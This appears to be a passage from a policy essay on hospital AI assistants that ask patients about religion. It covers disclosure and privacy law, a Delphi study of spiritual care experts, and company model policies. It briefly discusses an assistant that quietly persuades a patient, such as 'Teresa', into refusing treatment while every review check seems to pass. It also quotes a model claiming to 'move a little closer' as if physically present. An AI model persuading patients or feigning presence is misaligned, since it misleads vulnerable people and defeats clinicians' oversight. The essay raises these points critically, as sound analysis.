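California's AB 3030 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their health. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A letter or email must carry the notice at the top, and an online chat must display it throughout. A spoken assistant must give it aloud at the start and end. Patients must also get clear instructions for reaching a human. The law's full text is in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024).

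The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. A nurse who checks an AI-drafted email before sending it doesn't have to mention the AI. The exemption is of little use for a live interview, because nobody can review each reply before the patient hears it. It also wouldn't normally apply if a chaplain reviewed the message, because the law counts only people licensed or certified under a particular part of California's professional code, and private bodies certify chaplains.

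AB 3030 also covers less of an assistant's work than patients might expect. It applies to communications about a patient's "health status", which clearly include a discussion of Teresa's cancer and a ventilator. A question only about what gives her strength is harder to classify, but the assistant can avoid the problem by giving the notice at the start. The summary it sends to her doctor isn't a message to a patient, so AB 3030 doesn't require anyone to tell Teresa that AI wrote it. The law also doesn't cover public chatbots she uses on her own.

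A broader Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment, no later than the day of the service except in an emergency.

### One statement, two paths

Suppose Teresa says, "I've stopped going to Mass, but I don't want machines if God is calling me." She types it into a public chatbot at home one evening, and repeats it to the hospital's assistant the next morning. In the United States, the two copies would have different fates:

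| | Public chatbot | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | The company, its contractors, and courts or litigants with a legal order | Staff who treat her, the hospital's supplier, and in some cases her insurer or relatives |
| How long it lasts | As long as the company's terms allow | At least five years in a hospital that takes Medicare, or six years after discharge or death in a hospice |
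| Can she correct it? | She can add a message, and some states give her a right to correction | She can request an amendment |
| Can she delete it? | Usually, with exceptions | HIPAA gives her no right to |

HIPAA doesn't apply to the first copy, so the company's promises matter more there. Federal regulators can act if the company deceives its users, and some states protect religious information directly. California's consumer privacy law, for example, treats religious beliefs as sensitive and lets residents ask larger companies to correct or delete their data. Even a single company may keep some chats longer than others. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it use the chats to train models, and for 30 days if they didn't.

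Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. Deleting a chat also won't undo any training a company has already done on Teresa's words.

The hospital's copy has stronger legal protection, but more people may have a reason to read it, so the Sydney patient had reason to fear that "everybody knows" once something is typed up. HIPAA lets staff share information with a relative involved in the patient's care if the patient agrees or doesn't object, but only information relevant to that involvement. Teresa's sister might need to know about the condition on the ventilator, but she has no obvious need to know about Mass. If a note puts both in one sentence, staff could easily reveal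 too much.

Teresa can ask to see her record and to have it amended. The hospital may refuse if it considers the note accurate and complete, but she can then add a statement of disagreement. A note that left out "if God is calling me" is incomplete, so she would have good grounds for a correction, but she would have to notice the omission while she was well enough to complain.

She may have less control over the recording than over the summary in her chart. Her rights of access and amendment apply to records that the hospital uses to make decisions about her. The summary clearly qualifies, but the audio and transcript might not if the hospital keeps them only to check its software. In that case, she could correct the summary but might not be able to see the conversation it came from. Deleting the recording quickly would improve her privacy, but neither she nor her doctor could check later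 what she said.

In Europe, the GDPR would apply to both copies. The chatbot company would probably need Teresa's explicit consent to process what she said about her faith, because it isn't treating her. She could ask either organisation for a copy of her data, have mistakes corrected and add a statement to complete a partial record, for example by supplying a missing condition.

Teresa's right to have the hospital's copy deleted would depend on which exception the hospital had used. If it relied only on her consent, she could withdraw that consent and normally have the data erased. If it relied on the exception for care, it could usually keep the data, and national law might require it to. Germany, for example, makes doctors keep treatment records for ten years. A hospital should therefore decide which exception it relies on before the assistant asks anything. It would mislead Teresa if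 it asked for her consent and then refused to delete her answer because it had never needed that consent.

If Teresa copied her conversation with the chatbot into a message to her doctor, the hospital's rules would apply to that message. The chatbot company would still hold the original under its own terms, and correcting one copy would not change the other.

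## Should an assistant ask about religion, and on what conditions?

The law leaves many hospitals free to decide whether their assistants ask about faith. On balance, the arguments favour asking, but only where a clinician and a chaplain can follow up on the answer.

### The case for asking

In Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says the usual rule is that doctors do what patients want, provided the patient is competent to decide and the treatment isn't medically contraindicated. If Teresa's faith limits what care she wants, her doctor needs to know that to follow the rule.

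But the rule requires the doctor to know Teresa's wishes, and she could explain those without mentioning God. Her reasons matter most when something happens that nobody asked her about. Suppose two patients have refused "machines", and both develop kidney failure that a week of dialysis would probably cure. One refused because she believes machines prolong a death that God has begun. She isn't dying now, so she might accept dialysis. The other can't bear to depend on a machine for anything, and might refuse. A doctor who knew only that both had refused machines would probably treat the two patients the same way.

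A second argument for having an assistant ask about religion is that clinicians seldom do. An assistant would ask every time, but so would a nurse whose admission form included the question. The assistant improves on the form only if it follows up well, and none of the studies described here tested how well assistants follow up on answers about religion.

Chaplains can't see everyone. In the Chicago study, half of the hospital patients who wanted a spiritual conversation never had one. An assistant could identify such patients, but it can't create more visits. Suppose a hospital's chaplains make 40 visits a week, and an assistant raises the number of requests from 40 to 100. Sixty patients a week would then ask for a visit and not get one. The assistant could still be useful if it helped the chaplains find the 40 who needed them most.

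The last argument is that staying silent about religion isn't neutral. Wingate and colleagues make this point about everyday advice from chatbots on questions where people can reasonably disagree. The argument is stronger in a hospital, because staff tend to prolong life unless someone asks them not to.

*AI in Medicine*, an article in the Orthodox Jewish magazine *Jewish Action*, argues that medical software can look objective while reflecting its developers' priorities, such as saving money, and that even a doctor may not know what it takes into account. It cites a case in which GPT-4 gave opposite recommendations about the same patient depending on whether it was told to act as a physician or as an insurance reviewer. It argues that the definition of brain death also involves a choice of values, since no test can establish that a person dies when the brain stops working.

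This is an equally good reason to find out what a patient values and to make visible the values reflected in a model's advice. If a hospital asked about Teresa's faith and then gave her answer to a model whose advice hardly changed, it would have solved only half the problem. Asking about faith may lead her to give a more religious answer than she otherwise would, while not asking favours the ventilator. The hospital has to choose which influence it can better defend, and an open question that mentions faith as one possibility seems easier to defend than not asking.

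### What spiritual care specialists think

*Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study of what specialists think AI can and should do. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. Of the 149 people invited, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second. About six in ten of the final panel had a background in spiritual care or chaplaincy, and most of the others came from theology, medicine, ethics or computing.

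Eighty of the 83 panel members worked in North America or Europe. At least 53 were Christian, four were Jewish, three Muslim and three Buddhist, while 16 did not report a religion. The panel did not include patients.

The panellists thought AI was much better suited to paperwork than to patients:

| Task | Agreed that AI can currently help |
|---|---|
| Administrative and routine tasks | 95% |
| Providing information | 94% |
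| Documentation | 84% |
| Advance directives, life reviews and farewell letters | 74% |
| Creating supportive spaces, such as peer groups | 43% |
| Direct engagement with patients | 42% |
| Rituals | 42% |

An assistant that interviews Teresa and writes a note does two of these jobs, documentation and direct engagement. The item on engagement combined conversation with words of comfort and remote check-ins, so it doesn't show what the panel would think of an assistant that asked a question and passed on the answer. The table also lists what panellists thought AI could do, which may differ from what they thought it should do. They answered between May 2025 and January 2026, so they were judging older models than those available in December 2026.

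Their views on limits were firmer. About 95% agreed that AI should be only a support tool, with a human taking final responsibility, and 87% agreed that it must not perform sacraments or lead rituals. They disagreed more about the reasons. Nearly all (96%) wanted to limit AI's role in ethical and moral decisions, but only 41% agreed that such decisions should rest with religious authorities. Winiger and colleagues see this as a practical strength, because a profession can agree on rules without resolving its theological differences.

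The panellists ranked improved screening and triage highest among the benefits, and loss of human connection highest among the risks. In the second round, 38 of the 83 panellists (46%) thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 12 thought the opposite. In the first round, 75% of those who gave an opinion had favoured the benefits, but the second-round question added the answers "about equal" and "it depends". Among second-round panellists who took a side, 76% favoured the benefits, so opinion probably changed very little.

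The share of panellists who expected AI to be able to take over some spiritual care tasks in future rose from 54% to 80% after they saw one another's answers. Some may have learned from their colleagues' comments, and others may have moved towards the majority. Three of the researchers were also on the panel.

Warmenhoven, Aartsen and Notermans, of the spiritual care department at a Dutch hospital, published a reply, *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care* (2026). They point out that chaplains don't control how people use AI, because the public already takes existential questions to chatbots. They are writing about people in general, not hospital patients specifically.

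In *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?*, Hunter (2026) reports that 38% of readers who answered a survey in the magazine *U.S. Catholic* had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. Only 16% said they would be comfortable telling a chatbot something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, while 72% said they would not. The readers chose to take part, so the figures may not represent Catholics more widely.

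If patients already consult chatbots about God, a hospital can't keep AI out of their religious lives by forbidding its assistant to ask about religion. But this argument supports helping patients who raise the subject more clearly than it supports raising it with them, because a patient who asks a chatbot about God has chosen to do so, while one who is handed a tablet by her hospital has not.

### Presence and religious authority

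Hank Spaulding, a United Methodist pastor and hospital chaplain, argues in AI and Faith's *AI Can Write a Prayer. But Can It Pray With You?* that spiritual care depends on being present with the patient. A chaplain notices the photographs taped to the wall and the spouse asleep in a chair, and another person's suffering can change her. Spaulding connects this with the Christian belief that God responded to human suffering by becoming flesh rather than only sending better information. A patient who asks whether God heals people may really be asking whether she is allowed to hope.

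Warmenhoven and colleagues reach a similar view from a small experiment in December 2025. They told four models to act as spiritual care providers for someone sitting with a dying father. The models were fairly good at giving information and reassurance, but they treated the situation as a problem to solve. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote, "I move a little closer and take my time before I reply". A hospital shouldn't allow its assistant to pretend to be physically present.

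Warmenhoven's team also draws on the philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished between relating to another being as a full presence ("I-Thou") and relating to it as a thing ("I-It"). Buber thought a person could have an I-Thou relationship even with a tree, so the team leaves open whether a person could have one with an AI.

But an assistant can ask what Teresa wants her doctor to know without offering spiritual care. Spaulding himself accepts that AI can help patients find words for their feelings, and that a frightened person may take real comfort from it at two in the morning. Teresa may not separate the two, though. If she answers a question about ventilators by asking whether God has abandoned her, the assistant should tell her that it is a computer program, ask whether she would like to see a chaplain, and leave the question to the chaplain.

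A related objection is that a machine has no religious authority. Marcos Cruz, a 17-year-old Catholic who helps lead a parish youth group, wrote the essay that accompanied the U.S. Catholic survey. He fears that his generation is "mistaking the doorway for the room", though he understands the appeal of a chatbot that never gets irritable or says it is busy, and thinks it sometimes helps.

An observant Jew's treatment can depend on whose ruling she follows. Some rabbis have permitted orders not to resuscitate in particular cases, so a doctor who knows only that a patient is Orthodox can't tell whether she may have one. She may want her own rabbi to rule on it. An assistant could summarise the sources of Jewish law accurately and still give her an answer that her rabbi would not. It should record whom she wants to consult and how to reach him.

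The same caution applies in Islam. Islamic scholars also differ, as Merchant recognised when designing his Shia chatbot, and Ahmad stresses making decisions through consultation. An assistant needs no religious authority to ask a patient what she believes, but it would need that authority to tell her what her religion permits.

### Pressure, intrusion and lost chaplains

A patient depends on the hospital, so she may wonder why it wants to know her religion and whether her answer will affect her care. If the assistant asks only patients with Muslim names, those patients will have good reason to suspect profiling. The hospital can reduce this fear by asking everyone the same question, explaining why, and forbidding the assistant to guess anyone's religion. None of the studies described here asked patients whether an AI's question about faith made them feel pressured or profiled, so a hospital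 would have to find that out itself.

Asking about treatment can also reveal a prognosis. The article in Jewish Action notes that Jewish law addresses whether and how much to tell a fragile patient. The Belgian woman whose family had hidden her lung cancer from her could have realized she was seriously ill from a question about breathing machines. A clinician should therefore find out how much a patient wants to know before letting an assistant raise such questions.

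Secular patients may object, as some patients in Sydney did, that religion has nothing to do with their care. Each may be only slightly irritated, but an assistant that asks everyone will ask many people who don't want the question. Asking about non-religious convictions too is less intrusive and more useful. An atheist may feel as strongly about keeping her independence as Teresa does about answering God's call, and her doctor needs to know that too.

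Careful wording can't stop a hospital from using an assistant to replace its chaplains. Hospital managers decide how many chaplains to employ, and a record of hundreds of "spiritual conversations" with the assistant each month could make a smaller department look adequate. A hospital could guard against this by publishing the number of chaplain visits and how long patients wait for them, before and after it introduces the assistant. If visits fell while requests rose, that would suggest the assistant was replacing chaplains, as critics fear.

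### What AI companies' policies add

The experiments on moral judgements and spoken conversations suggest that an assistant asking about religion can also persuade patients. Doctors, nurses and relatives persuade them too, but a single model may talk to every patient in a hospital, so a slight tendency to favour one choice could shift thousands of decisions in the same direction.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, bears on this question. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,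 choose and act for themselves.

According to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, an assistant that predicts Teresa will refuse two weeks on a ventilator once she has thought about it must still write "undecided".

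Newsroom America reports that the revision also explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This could help an assistant remember the wedding, but it could also lead the assistant to infer Teresa's religion from something she mentioned months ago, which is the profiling that patients might fear.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and to care about her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. They should also interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", which would be a good rule for interpreting a patient's remark that "it's in God's hands". But Anthropic also asks Claude to respect the reasonable product decisions of the organisation that deploys it, so in a hospital the assistant's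 behaviour would depend partly on instructions that the patient never sees.

Wingate and colleagues claim that the 2025 Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution contain "almost no mentions of religion". Consistent with this, religion does not appear in OpenAI's five values or in the constitution's list of what a helpful model should attend to. But OpenAI has since replaced the version of the Model Spec they studied, and counting mentions is a poor test of a policy because a rule about respecting people's decisions covers religious decisions without naming them.

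Wingate's team suggests that models leave religion out as an unintended by-product of training, because the published policies don't require them to omit it. The policies alone can't show this, since companies also train models in ways they don't publish. The team's proposal for an explicit policy on religion is more persuasive. A hospital's policy could usefully require a model to report a patient's religious reason for refusing treatment as firmly as any other reason.

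Companies have also begun to consult religious leaders, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). An anthropologist warned in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) that this can favour some traditions and distort others. Fortune also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. That might be a defensible starting point for a public chatbot, but it would be a bad way to represent a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness, because most people don't share her objection to blood transfusions.

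Neither company's policy covers every hospital assistant. ED GOAL-AI, for example, runs on Alibaba's Qwen model, and Anthropic has specialised models that don't fully fit its constitution. A hospital therefore needs its own rules and has to test whether its assistant follows them.

### Conditions for asking

Suppose the assistant asks Teresa what matters most to her, then adds, "Some people have beliefs, religious or not, that affect which treatments they would want. Is there anything like that you'd like your doctor to know? You can skip this question."

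This wording lets a religious patient mention God and an atheist talk about independence. Skipping the question has to be as easy as answering it, and the note should record only that the patient gave no answer, since "declined to discuss religion" might make staff suspicious. Some patients will still feel obliged to reply. The hospital could find out how many by having someone outside the treating team ask patients afterwards.

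If Teresa answers, the note should use her own words, so that the assistant is less likely to replace her view with Catholic doctrine and doesn't claim religious authority. Her words may not be clear enough to act on, so the assistant should ask what they would mean for a particular treatment. It should not praise her faith or argue with it.

Before sending the note to anyone, the assistant should read it back to Teresa and ask for her approval. A tired patient may agree to anything that sounds roughly right, so it would be better to describe what the note would lead to: "If you got pneumonia tomorrow, this would tell your doctor that you'd accept a ventilator for a few days. Is that right?" A patient might object to that even if she would have agreed to the note itself. Teresa should also be able to approve part of the note, so that her doctor learns about her condition for the ventilator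 but not that she has stopped going to Mass. None of the studies described here tested whether this kind of read-back catches more errors.

The assistant also needs a way to reach a chaplain, and it should tell the patient how long the wait will be, even if nobody can come until Monday. A hospital with no chaplain could arrange for one to phone, or train a social worker to respond. A hospital that can do neither shouldn't use an assistant to invite patients to talk about their faith.

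Finally, a clinician should confirm the note with Teresa while she is well enough to talk. The doctor should ask Teresa to explain her wishes first, then compare her answer with the note, because opening with "I see you don't want machines" would be a leading question too. This takes time, but probably less than starting without a note. In an emergency the doctor may have only the note, so it should show whether a clinician has confirmed it.

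These conditions deal reasonably well with intrusion, misreporting and false authority, but less well with persuasion. If the assistant had talked Teresa into refusing a ventilator, she would approve the note and repeat the refusal to her doctor, and every check would appear to have worked. Only a comparison with human interviewers could reveal the problem, so hospitals should treat an assistant that asks about religion as an experiment. The Delphi panel would probably agree, since all 82 members who answered thought that AI in spiritual care must have evidence of safety and effectiveness.

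### Conveying a wish and granting it

Under the rule Brendel describes, doctors don't have to meet a religious demand just because it is clearly recorded, though some may worry that they do. If Teresa asked for chemotherapy that would only harm her, her doctor could refuse, but should explain why and help her get a second opinion. With an accurate note, they could at least argue about the treatment without also disputing what she had said.

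The assistant should therefore report a request in full even if it expects the doctor to refuse. If it softened "wants every possible treatment" to "hopes for further treatment", it would be making the doctor's decision. It also shouldn't promise Teresa that she will get what she asks for.

Clinicians can also apply a refusal more broadly than the patient meant. The article in Jewish Action reports that rabbis who allowed orders not to resuscitate warned that "Do Not Resuscitate" must never become "Do Not Treat". It also cites research suggesting that clinicians sometimes take such an order to mean that the patient wants less intensive care in general. A note that Teresa refuses long-term ventilation should also record what she still wants, such as antibiotics, a few days on a ventilator and every reasonable effort to get her to the wedding.

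### Patients who cannot speak

Almost none of these conditions can protect a patient who is already unconscious, because she can't skip the question, choose her words or correct the note. If she approved a note earlier, her family and doctors can use it, along with its date. Otherwise, an AI system can only offer a prediction, which she can't confirm.

Brendel is hopeful that AI can give families and doctors a better idea of the prognosis, but less optimistic that language models can work out what a patient would have wanted. The Jewish Action article describes more encouraging results from an unpublished University of Florida study, in which relatives correctly identified patients' wishes about 40% of the time and an AI system about 75%. On a yes-or-no question, 40% would be worse than guessing, so the study may have offered more than two choices or used unusually hard cases. The figures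 are hard to interpret until the researchers publish the study.

Perhaps even an accurate AI prediction of a patient's wishes should not settle a medical decision. Rabbinic authorities disagree about why families have a role in such decisions, and the article shows that their reasons lead to different conclusions about AI. Some hold that relatives have no independent standing, so doctors should follow the clinical facts and whatever they know of the patient's own values, which would include consulting an accurate predictor. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach suggested that we ask the family because they probably know best what the patient would have wanted. If an AI could predict this more accurately, its prediction could in principle override the family's answer.

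Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, by contrast, implied that we ask the family because a patient would want the people who love her to decide, even if they don't know what she would have chosen. A more accurate prediction doesn't weaken that reason. Drawing on these views and a conversation with Rabbi Asher Weiss, the article concludes that AI may advise but those closest to the patient should decide. It also suggests training people in both religion and AI to act as patients' advocates and as liaisons for their rabbis. Some Orthodox communities already have a model for this role in the religious supervisors who oversee fertility treatment.

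The disagreement is relevant outside Judaism because patients of any faith may hold either view. A father may want his children to carry out his wishes exactly, or to do what they can live with. While patients can still speak, an assistant could ask who should decide for them, whether that person must follow their stated wishes, and whether doctors may use a computer's prediction. The answers would help even if the patient had never thought about ventilators.

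If a patient never answered questions about her religion, the system should show her family the evidence behind its prediction and indicate when none of it concerns her faith. They may remember something the evidence leaves out, or know that she later changed her mind.
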